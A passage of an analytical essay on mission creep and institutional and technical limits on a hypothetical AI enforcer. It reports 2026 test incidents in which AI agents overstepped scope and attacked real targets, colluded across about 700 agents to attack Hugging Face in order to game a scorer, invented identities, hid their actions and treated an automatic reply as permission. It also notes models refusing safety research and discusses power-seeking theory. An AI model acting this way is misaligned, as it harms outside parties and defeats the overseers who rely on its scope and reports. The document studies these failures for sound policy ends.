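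Whether the wider targets count as creep depends on whether the baseline is the text of the model agreement or how inspectors applied it. The text always gave the Agency a "right and obligation" to see that safeguards applied to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which the Agency reads as including material that the state hides. Critics reply that the same sentence limits the Agency to "the terms of the Agreement", which mostly describe how to check declarations. For twenty years inspectors worked as the critics' reading implies. But the text is the better baseline because it was public when states signed it, and the Board openly confirmed the broader reading after Iraq.

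The Agency's role has expanded more than its safeguards have. Its statutory task of promoting health and prosperity covers cancer treatment and crop research, and since Russia's invasion of Ukraine it has taken on monitoring nuclear safety in wartime. In March 2026 Grossi told the Board that the Agency was responding to the attacks on Iran "in accordance with our mandate" by watching for radiological emergencies (IAEA (2026)), and in June he reported on a drone strike that damaged an electrical installation at a nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates (IAEA (2026)). He also attended talks between the United States and Iran in February to advise on verification.

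Few governments object to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety work, perhaps because it gives the Agency no new power over anyone. The Agency has kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine since September 2022. Ukraine asked for them, and Russia, which occupies the plant, lets them in.

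## Whether AI systems keep to an assigned scope

An AI enforcer's mandate could widen in two ways. The people who direct the system could enlarge its instructions, as legislators, presidents and police forces did in most of the cases since Somalia, and it is up to institutions to restrain them. Or the system could overreach by exceeding instructions that nobody had changed. Human staff also overreach. Border officials sent the FBI DNA from children below their department's age limit, and in one audit nearly a fifth of the FBI's searches of surveillance data broke the rules. The two-step test is easy to apply to overreach, because the granting body has not decided to widen the mandate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats unauthorized action by an AI model as a separate risk that needs its own safeguards.

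Most of the evidence on AI overreach comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026. In these tests, an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) has to break into a practice network or exploit a flaw in a program. The tests are comparable to enforcement because an enforcer would also have permission to intrude on some targets and not on others.

### AISI's tests in July

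The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model for cybersecurity, cheated in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. An overseer who relied on the system's account would miss much of the cheating, as the FBI's auditors missed searches that the bureau's software didn't log.

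A week later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their own tests, in which seven models had attempted a single challenge a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of those runs (8 percent), an agent had taken action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which is too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

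These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single long-running Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

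AISI had deliberately made overreach easier by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Errors in some prompts also led agents to conclude, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI explained that the agents had authority to attack only the simulated networks, and that the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI accepts that these conditions contributed to the overreach but doesn't think they fully explain it, since in some runs an agent overreached despite having the instructions it needed to finish the task as intended.

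The agents' purpose was always to solve the exercise, but their targets grew from a simulated network to real people, and their methods grew to include deception. The mandate of the NSA's phone-records program also widened in its targets and methods. An enforcer could likewise keep to its purpose of preventing catastrophe while exceeding every other limit on its power.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it has begun adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

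### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

A larger incident earlier that month is harder to blame on unclear instructions. On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

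Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The trouble usually began with agents whose exercise was impossible because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. The agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As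 far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on the method.

In their reasoning, the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, reasoning that the research would be useful to the whole group. They were also generally inclined to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly. At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out, according to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted on the forum LessWrong.

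If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent of OpenAI's agents used the message board, but nearly all of the board's established users joined the attack. Testing agents alone would not have warned that so many of these users would join. An enforcer that watched the whole world would presumably consist of many agents, and their contact with one another could matter as much as the reliability of each.

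The investigation took place over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact nonpublic information, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. A LessWrong reader still objected that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms.

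The incident is also weak evidence about ordinary products, because most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary that the agents tried to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

### Other incidents in 2026

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its own tests because an error had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent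 had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and nonpublic files.

OpenAI responded faster in another case. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years, but an AI agent can do far more in two and a half hours than an FBI field office could in the same time.

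### Clearer instructions and an automatic reply

On 28 September AISI published the results of a simulation that tested whether newer models would behave as Mythos 5 had. The simulation involved no real systems, and AISI again switched off the filters. It counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the exercise by planting malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

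AISI also tried clearer instructions that confined the exercise to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet. This counts against part of OpenAI's explanation of the July tests, because clear limits did not stop the attacks altogether.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Here the two ways a mandate can widen are hard to separate, because the model went beyond its scope, but whoever wrote the reply had also let it decide what its scope was. An enforcer's operators, with thousands of requests to answer, might easily do the same.

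AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently. It might break a rule because no real person could be harmed, or keep one because it has detected a test. AISI says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, where OpenAI's standard safeguards should block them.

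### Tests in which systems kept to their scope

OpenAI's own tests, which used different methods, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings the new model was significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions, gain excessive access or get around controls.

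| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, September: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, July: attempted to cheat | 12.6% | No figure |
| AISI, July: acted against real people or organizations | 1 run in 35 | No figure |
| OpenAI: higher-severity flags in 54,218 simulated internal tasks | 73 | 34 |

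Part of the disagreement may arise because AISI counted completed attacks, which require both an attempt and the skill to finish it, and GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking. If both models had attempted an attack in 40 percent of runs (an invented figure) and succeeded in about 16 and 73 percent of those attempts, the results would match AISI's. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general, including inventing fake identities, more often than the older models.

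OpenAI may also have tested situations close to those it had trained the model to handle. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its published safety assessment, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to clarify which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. The update includes the caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Socket complains that the launch announcement left out independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks that the system card describes. *GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's view that some of the model's better behavior is good news rather than a warning sign.

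In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. Two of Anthropic's models often refused to work on safety research at all, which is a different failure. An enforcer that refused legitimate work would stay within its mandate but might let a plot succeed.

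Results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone range from about one flag in 740 ordinary tasks to 48 percent in a test of whether it would overstep. No single figure gives its rate of overreach, because the tests count different things and most deliberately put the model under pressure.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On the day AISI published its simulation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization and for telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that internal tests also found more deceptive behavior than in the earlier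 model.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts that Jain told the Journal it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model.

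The decision shows that a developer can test whether a model keeps to its assigned scope and act on a bad result, even when that means giving up a commercial release. It also shows that a newer model can be worse at keeping to scope than the one before, so alignment does not necessarily improve with each version. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no failure rates, so it is impossible to tell how far the model fell short.

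OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI kept the test offline this time, and it measured skill rather than restraint. A setup error gave the models more access inside the network than the researchers had intended. Testers' errors also contributed to AISI's July incident and to Anthropic's. An enforcer's operators would make mistakes too, so it would have to show restraint despite them.

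### From test agents to an enforcer

AISI and OpenAI both point out that the public cannot use these models with the filters off. That should reassure people who use a chatbot, but an enforcer might need the hacking skills that the filters block, so the tests with filters off may be the closer comparison.

Preventive policing demands very high reliability, and an instruction never to miss a plotter is close to an impossible task. This is also worrying, since the agents in both July incidents overreached partly because they found no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI's trouble in balancing persistence against scope suggests that an AI enforcer persistent enough to catch plots might also treat its limits as obstacles.

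A future AI enforcement system could behave quite differently from today's models. Its developers might have solved problems that OpenAI and Anthropic have not, and a system that only sorted sensor data would have far fewer chances to overreach than an agent ordered to break into a network. Today's tests can show that AI systems don't reliably stay within their assigned scope in some demanding settings, but they can't provide a failure rate for a system that hasn't been built or given a task.

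Even good test results would be hard to interpret at the scale of an enforcer. GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags in 54,218 of OpenAI's simulated internal tasks. If an enforcer's work resembled those tasks, the same rate would produce about 5,000 flags in a single round of 8 million alarms. When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it oversteps in fewer than one task in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the real work closely enough that the system could not tell the difference.

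## Institutional limits on an AI enforcer

Even an AI enforcer that obeyed every instruction would need institutional limits, because the people who write its instructions could broaden them. Several writers doubt that any institution could confine such a power to its purpose. Others think advanced AI could keep an institution to its purpose for longer than people ever have.

### Could anyone confine such a power?

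In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) put the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more at 5 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 per year if the risk is constant. One scenario that scared him was a world government justified by exaggerated fears of doomsday. When he quoted these passages for Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea. The 5 percent is a guess about the future in general, so it can't show whether an AI enforcer would do more harm than good.

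In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argues that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose likely successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A worldwide AI enforcer could remove both obstacles, since software doesn't need a successor and there would be no rival states.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to Bostrom's remedy. They call governments' habit of answering threats with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex", and they expect fear of extinction to justify the most extreme powers. Their main precedent is the threat of sudden nuclear war, which led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control. They add that the armed forces, technology firms and states most likely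 to create catastrophic technologies often run the surveillance too. They would rather stop dangerous technologies directly, as governments seem to have done with weather modification for war after a 1976 convention.

Some of this evidence is weak. Cremer and Kemp cite a study as finding that more people died in natural disasters where executives used more emergency provisions. The study seems to be Bjørnskov and Voigt's, which measured the powers that constitutions allowed, not those that executives used. A ban on a technology that one person could build at home would need some way of finding that person.

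Bostrom's defenders say that critics mistake a conditional argument for a plan. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance pose astronomical risks. The commenter is right about the argument, because Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its risks. But the box of policy implications that opens his article says a general capacity to handle catastrophic inventions would need worldwide real-time surveillance, and a hurried minister could easily read that as advice. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might preempt a riskier one begun in a crisis. This has some support from the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

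*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do everything human workers can would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. AI officials would not die or retire. Their designers could keep an original copy of the system to consult when people disagreed about what a rule meant. An institution with military and economic dominance would have no outside enemy able to overthrow it.

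Such a system could also store its rules in many places and repair any copy that changed. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of changing in a given year, and the majority version then replaces the others. A system with three copies would lose its original rules about once in 3,400 years, and one with nine copies about once in 80 million years.

Mission creep may not be inevitable for an AI institution, because a narrow mandate could stay narrow indefinitely. A bad or badly worded mandate could last just as long. This argument is about what would be feasible, and it assumes AI systems that reliably follow their instructions, which the systems tested in 2026 did not.

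### How a narrow mandate reaches its critics

Suppose a law lets an enforcer prevent existential threats, and the first threat it names is an engineered pathogen. Each later extension of the enforcer's mandate has a reasonable argument behind it.

| Target | Argument for including it | People the enforcer may now act against |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen | Its release could kill everyone | Anyone who makes or holds it |
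| The laboratory | The enforcer can't wait until the pathogen exists | Staff of laboratories that have never made it |
| The ingredients | Anyone who buys them could set up such a laboratory | Suppliers and their customers, including hospitals |
| The publication | A paper explaining the method would save a plotter years of work | Scientists, editors and bloggers |
| The campaign to abolish the enforcer | Without the enforcer, nobody would stop the rest | Voters, journalists and legislators |

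The last step follows from ordinary risk arithmetic. Suppose the enforcer lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and a campaign that uses only argument has a 1 percent chance of abolishing it. The campaign then adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, or 80,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion. A laboratory with a one-in-10-million chance of causing extinction adds 800 expected deaths. By this calculation, the campaign is a hundred times more dangerous than the laboratory.

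A security mandate can't always stop at its first step. In Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear bombs, the government might first ban nuclear physics research and close university departments, and later seize batteries and magnets. Police raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. If bombs were that easy to make, a mandate that covered only finished bombs would fail.

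Disagreement over what counts as an "existential threat" makes the problem worse. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's earlier typology counts a permanent technological plateau as an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. Under that definition, a movement to halt technology permanently would be an existential threat. Others consider continued AI development the threat, so an enforcer built on one view might act against people whom an enforcer built on the other would protect. Limiting the definition to human extinction would avoid this, but it would also exclude permanent tyranny, the catastrophe an enforcer is most likely to cause.

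### A closed list and a draft treaty

An AI enforcer's mandate could be a closed list of forbidden acts that only an outside body can amend, rather than an open standard such as "existential threats." Section 215 of the Patriot Act replaced a short list of businesses with an open standard, which the government stretched to cover nearly everyone's call records. Lists also grow, as the list of offenses that put people in America's DNA database did, but legislators usually have to vote on each addition.

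A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, shows how hard it is to keep such a list closed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Governments and human inspectors would enforce the treaty, and its limits might well rule out building an AI enforcer.

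The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A company can tell in advance whether it would break rules like these.

The treaty's computing limits would soon be too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep blocking the same ability, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

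One proposed solution is to restrict research into better AI algorithms as well. This would keep inspectors out of people's homes, but it would extend the mandate to the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The restrictions could later expand to other approaches to AI.

It would also cover research that endangers the treaty's own verification. Banning a method of hiding training runs makes sense, but the same rule might also apply to a critic who publicly proves that the chip monitoring doesn't work. The ban on undermining the regime resembles the last step in the table, though it applies to research, not political campaigns.

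An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty, whose thresholds could change after it took effect. The drafters want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties so that the treaty can adapt quickly. The states in charge of enforcement would therefore also control the list of items the treaty covers. Approval by an outside body, such as all the member states voting together, would be a better check but slower. As a compromise, the council could add an item immediately, but the item would lapse after 30 days unless the outside body confirmed it.

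Cremer and Kemp would send policies like these to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who they think are unlikely to accept extreme measures. They are probably right about calm times, but early in the pandemic most people surveyed were willing to give up some rights. Bostrom expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An assembly would do more good if it met before the emergency and set limits that a frightened later assembly could not quickly remove.

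The treaty's drafters concede that governments could abuse its monitoring, but argue that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism because one to ten people might control superintelligence. That comparison assumes somebody can control a superintelligence, which the drafters think is unlikely with present methods. By their own reasoning, the main case for the treaty is therefore the risk of extinction, and the authoritarian risks of monitoring must be addressed separately.

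### Separating detection, judgment and force

Nuclear safeguards seem to have stayed narrow partly because the inspectors cannot punish anyone. An AI enforcer's powers could be separated in a similar way, with one body running the sensors, an independent court deciding whether a case fits the mandate's list of prohibited acts, and another body acting on the court's order. If the sensors picked up evidence of a burglary, the body running them would have no power to arrest the burglar.

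This separation fails if the court knows only what the detectors tell it. The judges who approved the wiretaps of Carter Page saw what the FBI chose to show them. In Mainz, the health office reportedly faked an infection to unlock the Luca app's guest records. The court would need its own investigators, access to the raw data and a lawyer who argues for the target. Separation also leaves force with governments that have their own interests. In Iran, two such governments bombed sites that inspectors had been monitoring.

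The main objection to requiring a court order is delay, since Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours. The enforcer could be allowed to take easily reversed steps without one, such as freezing a shipment or locking a laboratory for three days, but still need an order to detain people or search homes. If two rounds of screening left 8,000 false alarms, and three judges needed half a day for each, deciding them all within three days would take about 4,000 judges, which a world body could afford. Deciding the 8 million alarms from the first round would take 4 million judges, so the court can work only if the detectors are far more accurate than a single test. A freeze is also useless against some acts, because nobody can recall a recipe that has already spread online.

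### Rival keyholders

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must all give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. Requiring more parties to agree makes misuse less likely but makes it more likely that a genuine request will not be approved in time. If five keyholders decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving a misuse and a 10 percent chance of failing to approve a genuine request in time, then requiring all five to agree lowers the chance of misuse to 0.001 percent but raises the chance of failing to approve a genuine request in time to about 41 percent.

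| Approvals needed | Misuse gets through | Genuine emergency blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.05% |

Three approvals look like a good balance, but the system would still fail in nearly one emergency in a hundred, which is too often if it has to stop every plot. The figures also hold only if the keyholders make mistakes independently, and they may not. Rivals on the Security Council quickly agreed on Resolution 1373, which some governments then used against domestic opponents. China and the United States distrust each other, but each might approve the other's request to monitor dissidents in exchange for the same favor.

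Keyholders can also lose their keys. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. He also cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. Planners who fear that a keyholder will be slow or dead have a reason to hand out more keys, even though the design depends on having few keyholders.

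### When a supplier refused

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI. The department used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks under an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might help a foreign adversary.

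Officials said mass surveillance was already illegal and they had no intention of conducting it. They also said a contractor should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. These interim rulings concerned the government's punishment of Anthropic and did not decide whether the department may use AI to analyze Americans' data.

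"Any lawful purpose" is an open-ended standard that expands whenever the law, or government lawyers' interpretation of it, permits more. Anthropic's two exceptions were a short, closed list controlled by a company outside the government. But Anthropic could withhold only its own product, and a supplier's refusal blocks a use only if every capable supplier refuses. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Days later, it revised the terms to make the limit on domestic surveillance more explicit.

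The officials' complaint about accountability is also reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company's veto could lead to deaths in a real emergency. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind every supplier, and voters could remove the legislators who set them.

### Expiry dates that end something

Expiry dates don't slow the response to an emergency, but many have failed to end the powers they cover. American national emergencies continue if the president publishes a notice each year, and surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired because a court had already authorized it. An effective expiry date would cancel existing authorizations, require a vote to continue, and apply to each power separately, so that legislators could drop one without losing the rest.

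MIRI's draft treaty would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. These are serious problems, but requiring progress on them would make the end of a mandate against extinction depend on economic policy. The drafters defend the open-ended term by arguing that a five-year pause might be too short.

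The main objections to a fixed expiry date are that plotters could wait for it and that some dangers may never go away. When Section 215 expired in 2020, the FBI went back to the narrower pre-2001 rules instead of losing the power entirely. An enforcer's mandate could likewise shrink on its expiry date to cover only a few of the worst pathogens and weapons, which would give legislators less reason to renew the whole mandate out of fear.

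### Auditors with full access

Auditors work mostly after the event, so they would do little to slow an AI enforcer. The Justice Department's inspector general found the errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page because he could read the bureau's files, but auditors of the FBI's searches missed the searches that its software had not logged. An enforcer's auditors would need the raw records and the power to inspect the system that produces them. Neither the enforcer nor its sponsors should control the auditors' budget or appointments, since a president disabled the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by dismissing three of its members.

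Secrecy can hide mission creep. In Bostrom's story, the government can't fully explain its ban on physics research without revealing how to build the bomb, so the public can't compare the ban's purpose with its use. Auditors who knew the secret would have to keep it, but they could publish how many times the AI enforcer had acted under each item in its mandate and how many of those actions were mistakes. If publications rose from 4 percent of its cases one year to 30 percent the next, the public could see the mandate shifting without learning anything about the weapons.

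### Appeal and withdrawal

A right to appeal helps only people who know the enforcer has acted against them. Clarence Willcock could challenge his conviction over an identity card, and Jenny Paton's family could take Poole's council to a tribunal, but most targets of secret wiretaps never learn of them. The enforcer could be required to notify people within a fixed time unless a judge agreed to a delay, for example because accomplices were still free. A successful appeal should also remove the person's data from the system, or the same false alarm could recur.

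The ability to withdraw is the strongest limit on an enforcer and the hardest to reconcile with its purpose. Tracing apps closed partly because people could delete them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Bostrom's reasoning counts against allowing withdrawal, because a state that opted out of monitoring could put everyone else at risk, even if it did so to protect its citizens' privacy. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

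States might instead have a collective right to leave. If suspending the enforcer required a third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 governments, a single state that wanted to build a weapon could not escape inspection by itself. Governments that feared the enforcer would still have a way to stop it without fighting it. But a powerful state could bribe or threaten 65 smaller ones into voting for a suspension when it wanted to act. Making suspensions take months could prevent this, although it would do little for people the enforcer was already abusing.

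## Technical limits on an AI enforcer

Courts, keyholders and expiry dates restrain the people who run an enforcer. Engineers could also build limits into the system to keep it within a narrow mandate even when nobody is checking. Those limits would have to counter the pull toward general control that the goal of prevention creates.

### Why a prevention goal favors control

Many AI researchers expect agents with very different final goals to have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping rivals weak. They call this instrumental convergence. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

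Preventing catastrophe fits the pattern especially well. A machine that has to make a hundred paperclips can finish, but one that has to keep the risk of catastrophe as low as possible never does, because some risk always remains and one more camera, or one fewer opponent, would lower it slightly. Even without a corrupt official, the system could repeat the calculation that made a campaign to abolish the enforcer look deadlier than a laboratory.

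In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a formal theory of when agents tend to seek power. Their agent moves between a fixed number of states and collects a reward in each. They ask how many of the possible reward assignments make a given action the best one. Suppose the agent can end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six orders, and shutdown is the best ending in only two of them. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in one order out of a hundred. More generally, they proved that if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many reward assignments favor the first action as the second.

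*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) defines power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and a state that leaves two lasting options open has 2/3. The paper's proof that agents tend to seek power covers only those that always choose the best possible action, though Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behavior.

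Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how the modeler divides up the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same theorem, most goals now favor Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

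Thorstad also separates what is useful to an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks language models grasp such competing values. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused. That evidence looks weaker since July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. But they came nowhere near disempowering humanity, and Thorstad's main complaint is that nobody has shown agents would go that far.

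Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that AI agents will seek power by default. He proves that some kinds of power are useful for most goals, but also that no ranking of every situation by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent needs power to avoid a few terrible outcomes if it finds most outcomes acceptable, or to reach a few good ones if it finds most outcomes bad. The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when it has a real chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any alternative. Among many rivals, seeking power has serious drawbacks and often fails.

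An AI enforcer with worldwide sensors and the means to use force would be close to the case in which Tarsney's prediction is strongest. The dispute over counting goals also matters less here than it does for AI in general, because the enforcer's designers would choose its goal, and control would help achieve that goal whether or not it helps achieve most others.

### What the system sees

An enforcer can't repurpose information it never receives, as with the decentralized tracing apps. Arms control researchers have worked for years on how a country could prove that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. One answer is an information barrier, a device that measures the object but shows only a green or a red light. The owner then has to trust that the device doesn't secretly store the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that it doesn't always show green.

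A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods, describes a physical version for warheads:

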